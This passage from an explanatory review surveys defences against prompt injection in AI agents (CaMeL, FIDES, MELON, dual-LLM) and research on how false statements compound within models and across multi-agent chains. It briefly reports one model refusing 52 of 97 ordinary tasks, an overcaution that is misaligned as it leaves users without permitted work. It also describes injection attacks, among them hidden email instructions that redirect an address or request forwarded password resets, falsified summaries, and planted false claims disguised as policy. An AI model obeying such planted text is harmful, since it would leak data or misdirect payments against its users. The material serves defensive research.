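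Attackers also deliberately look for injections that a defense misses. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, therefore calls blocking 99% of attacks a failing grade in security. EchoLeak exploited such a gap with an email written as if for a human reader.

He et al. measured what happens after a defence flags a document. PromptGuard, a classifier that screens documents, stopped every attack that openly told Qwen3-4B to ignore its previous instructions. But it discards the whole document, including the part the user needs. Under that attack, the agent completed 19.5% of its users' tasks with PromptGuard and 46% with no defence. A different attack, which used the names of the agent's tools, still succeeded 31% of the time against PromptGuard.

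MELON checks actions instead. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden, and if the agent still tries the same action, the document probably prompted it. MELON cut the average success rate of five prepared attacks on Qwen3-4B from 33.3% to 3.9%. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 61.9% to 54.6%, since some legitimate actions depend on what a document contains.

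### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its job requires. In joint guidance, Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain describe a purchasing agent much like the wholesaler's. The organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at installation. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs attribute these actions to the trusted agent. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

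That advice rules out much of what people want agents to do. An assistant that answers email has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting such an assistant into two models, a design he called the dual-LLM pattern. A planning model uses the tools, and a quarantined model without tools reads the outside text. The planner never receives that text or the quarantined model's output. It refers to the output by a label, such as "summary 1", so an instruction hidden in an email reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot act on it.

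The quarantined model can still return a false value. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An injection in the notes can supply the attacker's address, and the planner then sends the document to the attacker. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a comparison of designs with machine-checked proofs, also found that the plain dual-LLM pattern can leak private notes.

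### CaMeL on one email task

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, adds a record of where every value came from. Willison explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The email could also contain hidden instructions for any AI system to give the attacker's address as Bob's and to forward the user's password resets.

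1. The planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it as outside data.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the attacker's address. The order to forward password resets has no effect, because the program contains no such step.
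4. The interpreter gives the address the same tag as the email it came from.
5. Before sending, the interpreter applies a rule that reminders may go only to trusted recipients. The address is not on the user's list, so the interpreter stops and asks the user.

No language model takes part in the final check, so clever wording cannot override the rule. But somebody has to write and maintain the rules, and the user has to read the approval requests. Willison worries that users will see so many requests that they approve them all.

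### The cost in unfinished tasks

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. With the rules on, no attack succeeded in any run that finished, but the agent completed only 37.5% of ordinary tasks. With the rules off, it completed 67% with one model and 71% with the other. Many of the tasks require something the rules forbid, such as reading a bill from a file and paying it.

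Writing the plan before reading any outside text provided much of the security by itself. In about two thirds of task-attack pairs, an ordinary plan for the task would contain no step the attacker could use. The one exception came when a user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file precisely. The planner wrote a program that would carry out any instructions the file contained, which gave control back to the attacker when the rules were off.

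In other tests, CaMeL reduced task completion by different amounts. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks across AgentDojo but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw's own design completed 59. He et al. found a much smaller drop in task completion on Qwen3-4B, from 61.9% to 57.7%, but 1.7% of attacks succeeded. The groups used different models and adapted CaMeL differently, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

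Stronger models seem to lose less performance when they use CaMeL's fixed plans. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested these plans, without any data rules, in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On a set of professional tasks, performance fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On a separate set built from AgentDojo, the plans cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%.

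All the attacks that still worked exploited messages between agents. One agent copied text from a website into a message, and the next agent treated the whole message as its user's instructions. Giving every agent its own copy of CaMeL therefore doesn't secure the group. When Peters-Gill and colleagues made agents send instructions and outside data through separate channels, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed only slightly fewer tasks than before.

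### Labels for trust and secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system designed to hide less from the planner. Each piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. Anything made from several pieces carries the restrictions of all of them. If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one document and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may receive a summary of both.

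FIDES replaces only untrusted results with labels, so the planner sees trusted ones directly. The planner can also ask the quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers. For example, the decision to create a calendar entry may depend only on whether an email requests a meeting, and a yes or no is too short to contain an attacker's instructions. An attacker could still make the quarantined model answer wrongly. Costa and colleagues left these questions out of their AgentDojo tests, so their effect there is unknown.

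In those tests, run on the older model GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent with no rules, and none succeeded against FIDES with its rules on. The ordinary agent completed 75% of office tasks and 93% of chat tasks. Applying the rules to it without hiding anything cut those rates to 37% and 20%. FIDES recovered part of that loss, completing 59% and 48%, but it completed only 41% of travel tasks, compared with 73% for the ordinary agent under the same rules.

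### Attacks that break no rule

Suppose an assistant built like CaMeL summarises the morning's mail. One message contains hidden instructions to leave out a customer's complaint. The quarantined model follows them, and the interpreter shows the user the false summary. No rule forbids this, since users may read summaries of their own mail. Costa and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in FIDES, where an injection could produce an empty summary. A stricter rule could keep untrusted text out of the result, but then the assistant could not summarise mail from strangers.

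Payments can fail in the same way. If a user tells an agent to pay the bill in a certain file and an attacker has replaced the file, the agent does what the user literally asked by paying the attacker. The tags don't prevent this because they record where a value came from, not whether it is true. Garby and colleagues built their own system with a machine-checked proof of how data can flow through it, but two of 1,296 attacks still succeeded, both in this situation. CaMeL's designers had already encountered this case and excluded it from the threats they meant to stop.

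Some jobs are impossible for a planner that cannot see untrusted text. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes the general case, in which the steps of the task are written in untrusted data. For example, a user might ask an agent to work through a list that a colleague emailed.

The tracking software can also have gaps. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL updates a value's tag only when the program changes the value, so a program can reveal a secret by leaving a value unchanged. For example, it could start with the word "rich" and replace it only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the word stays tagged as public even though it reveals that the balance is high. Most tests of these designs use attacks prepared in advance, and *CapLite* (2026) cites critics who argue that defences outside the model have not yet been tested against adaptive attacks.

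### Can the problem be solved inside the model?

In a December 2025 post, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) questioned three defences against prompt injection: detecting injections, training models to put instructions above data, and marking which text is data. It argued that all three try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the agency as saying that injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be, though the article's own summary makes the stronger claim that such measures are doomed to failure. The Record reports that the agency advises treating injection as a risk that no product can remove and managing it through design and operation, which may mean using models for fewer things.

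Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described how the company trains automated attackers to find weaknesses in its browser agent before criminals do. OpenAI conceded that injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", but Gizmodo quotes the company as optimistic that a fast cycle of finding and fixing attacks can keep reducing the real-world risk. The two organisations agree that a complete cure is unlikely, but disagree about how much protection a better-trained model can provide, and so about which jobs are safe to give an agent.

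In tests reported by Peters-Gill and colleagues in 2026, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 prepared attacks with no outside defence, and Claude Fable 5 resisted 98.5%, so training can clearly provide strong protection. But the team warns that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect the choice of attacks, since large-scale adaptive testing has produced some successful attacks on every frontier model examined. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, perhaps because it associated the test environment with attacks.

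The NCSC's position is stronger for an agent that can pay suppliers. Even if the model is rarely fooled, an attacker can keep trying until it is, whereas a payment limit enforced by ordinary software holds however persuasive the injection is. But such limits don't prevent false summaries. Only something that understands the text can notice that a summary omits a customer's complaint, so OpenAI's work on the model itself matters more for that kind of harm than any rule about where data may go.

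## Why does one false statement lead a model to make more?

In a task with many steps, even a small error rate will usually produce a mistake somewhere. Self-conditioning, a model's tendency to build on its own earlier output, can then make further mistakes more likely. Researchers have found this effect in many models, though its size depends heavily on the task and on whether the model reasons before it answers.

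### How small error rates add up

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability 0.99, whatever happened before. The chance that it gets 100 steps right in a row is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around to find how long a task can be if the model is to finish it with a given chance of success, *s*:

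number of steps ≈ ln *s* / ln *p*

Here *p* is the accuracy per step. A model with 99% accuracy has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance at about 693 steps. Raising accuracy by less than one percentage point therefore lets a model complete a task about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) reports that, in tasks agents carry out by typing commands, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Over six segments, their pass rates fell to 47% and 16%, which widened the gap between them. The per-segment averages are geometric means, which reproduce the six-segment figures by definition, so they don't show whether trouble in one segment affects the next.

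Ord applied the same idea to real tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), proposing that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. In 2026 Ord dropped this hypothesis and concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that a curve of success rates against task length can't establish whether the risk falls during a task. Suppose an agent never fails on half of all tasks and fails at a constant rate on the rest. Its success rate drops quickly as tasks get longer and then levels off near one half. The risk seems to fall during a task, even though it is constant within every task.

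Treating steps as independent is also too pessimistic for ordinary text. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out that models often correct themselves partway through an answer and that a few key tokens carry most of the risk. If 10 tokens in a 100-token answer each have a 1% error rate and the other 90 each have a 0.01% rate, the chance of an error-free answer is 0.99^10 × 0.9999^90 ≈ 0.90, compared with 0.37 if every token has a 1% error rate. Both effects make errors in long outputs less likely than the simple formula implies, although a model's tendency to build on its own mistakes makes them more likely.

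### Defending a wrong answer

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, demonstrated this tendency in ChatGPT and the original GPT-4. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions in three sets: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given university, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models almost always answered "yes" or "no" before explaining. GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. In a separate session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

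The researchers did the same with the false claims in the models' other wrong answers, giving each claim back to the model that had made it. ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as wrong, and GPT-4 identified 87%. So most of these claims did not come from gaps in knowledge. A habit of answering "no" could explain the prime-number results, because it would produce both the original error and the correct reply to the check, which was always "no". It can't explain the results for the other two sets, where the models' original mistake was to answer "yes".

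Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to models answering before they reason. Some questions take several steps to work out, but a model that opens with "yes" or "no" has to choose in a single step. Its training then favours text that fits what it has already written, and a "no" is usually followed by a reason. If the answer is wrong, any reason that fits it will be false too.

Asking the models to think step by step eliminated errors on the senator questions and reduced error rates to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a false claim that it could recognise as false when checking it separately. Reasoning first made initial errors less common but did little to stop the model from building on them.

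### A running total with planted mistakes

Zhang and colleagues compared a model's answers in two settings without altering what it had already written. Sinha and colleagues did alter it, using a task simple enough to separate new errors from inherited ones. They gave the model a list that assigned a number to each of 100 common words. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong.

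All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the main test, with 32 billion weights, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. The models could easily look up numbers and add them when each skill was tested separately. They made mistakes because they also had to keep track of the total.

The researchers then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals rose. Models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also got worse when it contained errors, so greater size did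 not solve self-conditioning.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from a useful ability. Models can learn a new task from a few examples in the context by continuing the pattern they find there. When the history is full of wrong totals, the same ability may lead the model to produce more of them.

This effect is easy to overestimate in real tasks, because hard tasks cause both early errors and final failure. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in a text-based simulation of household chores. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of runs without a failed command, but in only 6.7% of runs where failed commands and their error messages filled at least 40% of the context. The team then inserted one to three failed commands into unfinished runs, choosing commands that changed nothing in the simulated house. This lowered the success rate by 1.9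 to 3.8 percentage points more than inserting the same amount of neutral text. Most of the 33-point gap is therefore probably due to harder tasks, although the worst runs also contained more failures than the team inserted.

Making a task longer can lower a model's accuracy even on the first steps. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, Zhao gave a model the same problem at two lengths and scored only the steps that both versions shared. In all four, accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version, and the longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for much of the drop. Earlier mistakes are therefore only one possible reason that a model does worse on a long task.

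### What reasoning models changed

When Sinha and colleagues switched on thinking mode in the Qwen3 models, which makes them reason before each answer, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers.

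Other remedies worked less well. Telling models to check their previous total helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks filled up their context and accuracy later collapsed. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped, but that works only when a task doesn't depend on earlier turns.

Reasoning protects models less when the earlier mistake is a wrong solution to the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a wrong solution to a problem and told them to check it before writing their own. On one set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, and GPT-OSS-20B's fell from 52% to 18%. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy. In a number puzzle where the researchers could compare the structure of solutions, the models' attempts were closer to the wrong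 solution when they had seen it than when they started from scratch.

Qwen3 models resisted wrong totals in one study but followed wrong solutions in the other. A likely reason is that a full solution, unlike an old total, contains reasoning that the model can start following again.

Closed models lost much less accuracy in Cheng and colleagues' tests. With one wrong solution in the context, GPT-5 lost at most about 6 percentage points on any of four mathematics sets, and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most 4. The sets contained only 10 to 21 problems each, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

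*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found a far larger effect in GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 43 problems about shapes, accuracy fell by an average of 37% when the conversation included an earlier wrong answer from the model. Nothing in these conversations suggested that the answer was wrong, whereas Cheng and colleagues had told their models to check. In three small open models, accuracy fell by 10% to 42% after one earlier mistake and by 24% to 62% when the same mistake appeared five times. Nam and colleagues reduced the effect by training small models on conversations with planted errors, so it isn't a fixed property of language models.

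### Fewer errors at the start, a steeper rise

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) is the most detailed study of how false statements build up within a single answer. It covers Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights and fewer models from two other open families, OLMo 3 and Llama 3. The models wrote long answers to questions from three benchmarks, one on biographies, one on general subjects, and one on topics people had asked chatbots about. Claude models split each answer into claims and checked them against web searches or, for the third benchmark, a fixed collection of pages. Chakrabarti then estimated how the share of false or unsupported claims changed from the start of an answer to the end.

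Larger models generally started with a lower error rate, but that rate rose more steeply relative to its starting value. Across the three benchmarks, the starting rate fell by a factor of up to 7 as model size increased, while the relative rise grew by a factor of up to 39. The table shows the Qwen3 results on general subjects, with the last two columns calculated from Chakrabarti's figures.

| Weights | False claims at the start | Relative rise | False claims at the end | Rise in percentage points |
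|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 14% | 72% | 9 |
| 1.7 billion | 38% | 49% | 57% | 19 |
| 4 billion | 27% | 87% | 49% | 23 |
| 8 billion | 21% | 97% | 42% | 20 |
| 14 billion | 19% | 82% | 34% | 15 |
| 32 billion | 11% | 153% | 28% | 17 |

In percentage points, the rise is largest in the model with 4 billion weights and smaller in the three larger models. Much of the growth in the relative rise comes from dividing by a lower starting error rate. On the biography questions, about 90% of the claims from the model with 1.7 billion weights were false at the start, so its error rate could have risen by at most about 11% in relative terms.

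Errors can become more frequent as an answer gets longer without one false claim causing another. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the rise in OpenAI's GPT-4o to the model running out of facts it can recall reliably. The share of correct claims in its biographies fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. Its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate when 400 words covered two parts of a person's life than when they covered only one.

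They also tested directly whether an early error leads to later ones. They changed facts in the first sentence of a biography, such as the date of birth, and had GPT-4o write the rest. Later sentences were 91.2% accurate after a false opening and 90.8% accurate after the original one. Harrison Ford's date of birth, for example, has little to do with which films he made, so the model did not have to make the rest of his biography fit the mistake. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the model had to justify a wrong answer.

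An error does most damage when later steps depend on it. When researchers plant an error partway through a model's reasoning, the model may ignore it and still reach the right answer, correct it, or carry it through to a wrong answer (*From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, 2026). Errors can carry through at many points in a data analysis because each step uses earlier results. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long analyses, the most common type of error specific to long tasks was a step that was correct in itself but used a wrong earlier result. Errors can carry through in this way even if the model doesn't self-condition.

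### A two-state example

Chakrabarti also compared how often models made a false claim after a false one and after a true one. The main comparison used only answers that contained both true and false claims, to reduce the effect of subjects the model knew nothing about. In the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights, a false claim was 1.08 times as likely after a false claim as after a true one. In the Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights, it was 1.71 times as likely. The comparison didn't include any larger models.

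In the 8-billion-weight model, 29% of claims were false after a true claim and 50% after a false one. Suppose that only the previous claim matters. If *f* is the long-run share of false claims, then

*f* = 0.29 × (1 − *f*) + 0.50 × *f*

*f* = 0.29 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 0.37

If a false claim had no effect on the next, the share of false claims would be 29%, so carry-over adds about 8 percentage points. This effect fades quickly. A false claim raises the chance that the next claim is false by 21 percentage points, the second by about 4 (0.21²), and the third by about 1 (0.21³). In total, each false claim adds about 0.27 more on average (0.21 + 0.21² + 0.21³ + …).

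In this model, errors come in short runs but don't build up without limit. The error rate levels off after three or four claims, so this kind of carry-over can't explain a rise that continues to the end of a long answer. Either errors have a longer-lasting effect, as in the running totals, or something else causes the rise, such as the language model running out of familiar facts.

The smallest model makes a false claim 74% of the time after a true one and 80% of the time after a false one, so about 79% of its claims are false in the long run. Its false claims have less effect on what follows mainly because most of its claims would be false anyway. In models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, a false claim raised the chance of another by 20 or 21 percentage points. The ratio between the two rates rose with size because errors after a true claim became rarer.

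Even these comparisons don't prove that one false claim caused the next. A biography may move from an actor's famous films to an obscure stage career, where several claims in a row are hard to get right. Restricting the comparison to mixed answers only partly solves this problem.

### Bias, risk and an intervention

To look for a cause, Chakrabarti compared each model's word choices with those of a stronger reference model. For each possible next token, the disagreement δ is

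δ = ln(model's probability) − ln(reference model's probability)

The bias is the average of δ over the tokens the model might draw, and the risk is its variance, so that

average of δ² = bias² + risk

Suppose a model is about to name someone's birthplace and gives two towns a 50% chance each, while the reference model gives them 90% and 10%. The values of δ are ln(0.5/0.9) ≈ −0.59 and ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 1.61. Their average is 0.51, so bias² is 0.26, and the risk is 1.21. Most of the disagreement therefore depends on which town the model draws. If it draws the town to which the reference model gives 10%, that town is in the context and later text has to fit it.

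In the Qwen3 models, both risk and bias shrank as model size grew, but bias shrank faster, so risk rose from 31% of the total at 1.7 billion weights to 49% at 14 billion. When a false claim began, the model's uncertainty rose and then fell back by half within one token, while its disagreement with the reference took about three to five tokens to fall back by half. A model can therefore seem confident again while it still disagrees with the reference, which is a problem for detectors that rely on its uncertainty.

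The intervention reduced risk while holding bias constant. Wherever the reference model strongly favoured a token that the main model underrated, the software adjusted the main model's probabilities over a window of two tokens:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(−λ(δ − μ)² + νδ)

Here μ is the average disagreement. A larger λ makes tokens with unusual values of δ less likely, and ν keeps the average at μ. Chakrabarti tried this on six models with 1 to 14 billion weights, and it removed 35% to 74% of the false claims in the rest of the answer. In Qwen3-14B, for example, the share of false claims fell from 21.9% to 8.8%. Changing the settings to increase the risk brought little or no improvement in the four Qwen3 and OLMo models, which suggests that the benefit didn't come from merely disturbing the output.

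These figures are a best case because Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results. The four Qwen3 and OLMo tests also used only about 20 answers each. The method needs the stronger reference model to run alongside the weaker one at every step, and anyone who can do that could usually ask the stronger model instead.

A second version adjusted only the words between a false claim and the next claim, and prevented 21% to 60% of the false claims that had originally come next. The test used only answers in which the second claim was false, and some of those claims would probably have come out true if the model had generated them again without the adjustment. The result is therefore weaker evidence that one false claim leads to another than it appears.

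### Are bigger models less reliable?

The larger Qwen3 models in Chakrabarti's paper were generally more reliable in the usual sense, although its abstract opens with the sentence "Bigger language models are less reliable." On general subjects, the largest model's error rate at the end of its answers was 28%, lower than the smallest model's 63% at the start. Over whole answers, the share of supported claims rose from 37% for the smallest model to 75% for the largest. On the other two benchmarks, the 32-billion-weight model did slightly worse than the 14-billion-weight one, but both did far better than the smallest.

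In these results, a larger model's errors are more concentrated towards the end of its answers, so someone who checks only the opening will get too favourable an impression of the rest. A reader would notice the smallest model's errors almost at once.

It is unclear how far this applies to the models most people now use. Chakrabarti tested no closed frontier models and ran the open ones with thinking mode off. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, turning thinking mode on removed self-conditioning. The nearest evidence from closed models is mixed. Early errors hardly spread in the biographies GPT-4o wrote and had little effect on GPT-5's mathematics, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models did much worse when their earlier wrong answers went unchallenged.

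## Do errors grow or shrink when several agents pass work along?

A model working alone tends to build on its own mistakes. A second agent might catch a mistake or build on it too. Experiments have found both. In one, a measure of hallucination fell by about a third over three agents. In another, a single planted error reached every agent in five of six systems.

A simple calculation shows how both results are possible. Let *f* be the share of false claims in the work one agent hands to the next. Suppose the next agent corrects each false claim with probability *c* and turns each true claim into a false one with probability *n*. The new share of false claims is

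*f*′ = *f*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *f*)*n*

Errors shrink if *f* is above *n*/(*n* + *c*) and grow if it is below. Suppose that 20% of the claims are initially false and that each agent makes 5% of the true ones false. If agents correct 35% of false claims, the share of false claims falls to 17% after one handoff and eventually settles at 12.5%. If they correct only 10%, it rises to 22% and settles at about 33%. The experiments below differ mainly in *c*, because some gave the next agent good reason to doubt a false claim and others gave almost none.

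### A falling score over three agents

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of agents, half with two agents and half with three. The questions covered ten subjects, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. Software split every answer into single claims and gave each a hallucination score from 0 to 1. The score depended on how closely the claim matched a list of reference facts and on a language model's judgement.

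In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the third, but factual accuracy, measured separately, also fell from 0.789 to 0.769. Both can fall partly because the scoring treats a claim as unsupported if it resembles nothing on the reference list, even if it is true. An agent can therefore lower its hallucination score by leaving out unusual details. Of the individual claims the team followed from one agent to the next, 54.6% were corrected or became less wrong, and 7.3% became more wrong. Another 15.2% disappeared or were "overcorrected", meaning the next agent distorted or needlessly removed something true.

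A bigger problem with the headline result is that the three agents ran on different models. GPT-5.3's average score over the whole experiment was 0.417564, exactly the average of the first-agent scores in the two kinds of chain. LLaMA-3-70B's average was 0.272413, identical to the third agent's score. DeepSeek-V3 wrote 500 answers, the same number as the second agents wrote. GPT-5.3 therefore almost certainly always went first, DeepSeek second and LLaMA third. If LLaMA scores lower on this measure whatever its position, the average would have fallen along the chain even if no agent had corrected another.

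In another test in the same paper, Jamshidi and colleagues put the three models in all six possible orders and measured the final answer, which helps separate the two effects.

| Last model | Final hallucination score | Final factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-70B | 0.263 and 0.271 | 0.772 and 0.769 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 and 0.304 | 0.776 and 0.781 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326 and 0.338 | 0.789 and 0.791 |

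GPT-5.3 averaged about 0.418 when it answered first and 0.332 when it answered last, so seeing two earlier answers seems to have lowered its score by about 0.085. Putting LLaMA last instead lowered the score by another 0.065. On this estimate, a little over half of the original fall came from the agents' work on earlier answers and the rest from the choice of final model. The estimate is rough because the paper doesn't report how many runs each order had.

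The choice of final model also seems to explain the loss of accuracy. When GPT-5.3 went last, accuracy was about the same as when it worked alone (0.792), but the hallucination score was clearly lower. This is some evidence that agents can improve each other's answers, but the reported trade-off between fewer hallucinations and lower accuracy may be mostly a difference between GPT-5.3 and LLaMA.

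The design also included two tests that would have been more informative, one with chains of five and seven agents and one with deliberately inserted errors, but the paper reports no results for either. It also describes the chain with an equation much like the one above, in which the score settles at a fixed level after many handoffs, but leaves estimating its constants to future work.

### An epidemic model of a false statement

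Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed a single false statement through a group of agents, using mathematics from the study of epidemics. An agent "adopts" the error when its output asserts the statement or relies on it. Mentioning the statement in order to reject it doesn't count. If *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the error at round *t*, then

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*))]

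Here β is the probability that a message from an agent with the error passes the error to a reader, and δ is the probability that an agent drops the error in a given round. The first term covers agents that already had the error and kept it. The second term covers agents that pick it up. Its product runs over every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads.

Under this equation, an agent is more likely to adopt an error when it reads it from more colleagues. If β is 0.3, the probability is 0.3 after reading one misinformed colleague and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 after reading two. The equation treats the two messages as independent, even if both colleagues copied the statement from the same place.

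When few agents have the error, it spreads if

βρ > δ

The spectral radius of the connection graph, ρ, measures how strongly the connections let a message circulate and come back. In an invented example, four agents have β = 0.3 and δ = 0.6. If they form a star, one manager exchanges messages with three workers who don't talk to each other, and ρ is √3, about 1.73. If they form a mesh, every agent reads every other, and ρ is 3.

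Star: 0.3 × 1.73 ≈ 0.52, which is below 0.6, so the error dies out

Mesh: 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, which is above 0.6, so the error spreads

The agents are equally likely to accept an error they receive in both cases, and only the connections differ. Even in the mesh, the equation predicts that each agent's chance of holding the error levels off at a little over one in four, because at that point agents drop the error as fast as others pick it up.

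The threshold is misleading for a one-way chain, such as a company's simple pipeline. There ρ is 0, because nothing an agent writes comes back to it, so the formula predicts that an error can't grow. But the error can still travel from one end to the other. If each handoff passes it on with probability 0.9, it reaches the fourth agent in a single pass with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. In Xie and colleagues' own test of a five-agent chain, 92% of the agents ended up with the planted text.

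The team estimated β and δ by planting text in groups of five agents and fitting the equation to the results. The estimates of δ were between 0 and 0.025, so agents hardly ever dropped what they had picked up. But the planted text was a meaningless random codeword, so the agents had nothing to correct. When the team fitted the equation to attacks that used false claims, δ was just as low, but the attackers had worded those claims to be persuasive. Neither result shows how often agents would catch an ordinary mistake.

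### Planted errors in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues also planted errors in groups of three or four agents built with six common software frameworks. In the first experiment, they put an outdated notice about a change of data source into one agent's standing instructions. In the second, an attacker added a single message containing a false claim, either stated plainly or disguised as company policy or an urgent security fix. The table gives the share of agents that had adopted the notice by the end of the first experiment, and the share of runs in the second in which the disguised claims reached the finished work.

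| Framework | Connections | Agents that adopted the notice | Disguised claims that reached the finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | chain | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| MetaGPT | chain | 100% | 94.4% |
| LangGraph | star | 100% | 99.7% |
| CrewAI | star | 100% | 42.2% |
| AutoGen | mesh | 100% | 98.6% |
| CAMEL | mesh | 100% | 99.7% |

The first experiment is weak evidence about mistakes that agents make themselves, because the agent that received the notice had good reason to trust its own standing instructions. The experiment does show that the other agents rarely questioned what that agent told them.

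Wording made a very large difference in the second experiment. Plain false claims reached the finished work in few or no runs in almost every setting. The one clear exception was MetaGPT on multi-step mathematics problems, where they succeeded 46.7% of the time. The agents could evidently ignore or reject a false claim, but they stopped doing so when it sounded official. A hallucination inside a real company might fall between these cases, because nobody designs it to persuade, but a colleague's confident summary carries more authority than a stray message.

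How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. When Xie and colleagues planted the error with the manager of a star network, all the agents adopted it. When they planted it with a worker, only 15.9% of agents did in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph, because a worker's error can reach the other workers only through the manager. Network shape alone doesn't predict the result, since CrewAI and LangGraph are both stars but disguised claims succeeded more than twice as often in LangGraph. Xie and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how the two frameworks route messages and coordinate work.

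They also argue that errors become harder to reverse as work goes on. When they intervened at rounds 2, 4 and 6, they found an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of contaminated work. That count would rise with any delay, even if the agents readily accepted corrections. It measures how much work needs cleaning up and doesn't show that late corrections fail more often.

### What the 17-fold figure counts

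Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that teams of independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times. This cannot mean that the teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers, because a single agent already failed 53.4% of the tasks in their experiments. A team that failed every task would have had only 1.87 times as many failures.

The experiments compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks, including financial research, web browsing and software repair. In independent teams, agents worked separately, and software joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralized teams, an orchestrator divided the work and checked the results. In decentralized teams, the agents debated, and hybrid teams combined an orchestrator with some direct discussion between agents.

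Kim and colleagues define two different measures of error amplification. The task-level measure is a ratio of failures:

share of tasks the team failed ÷ share of tasks the single agent failed

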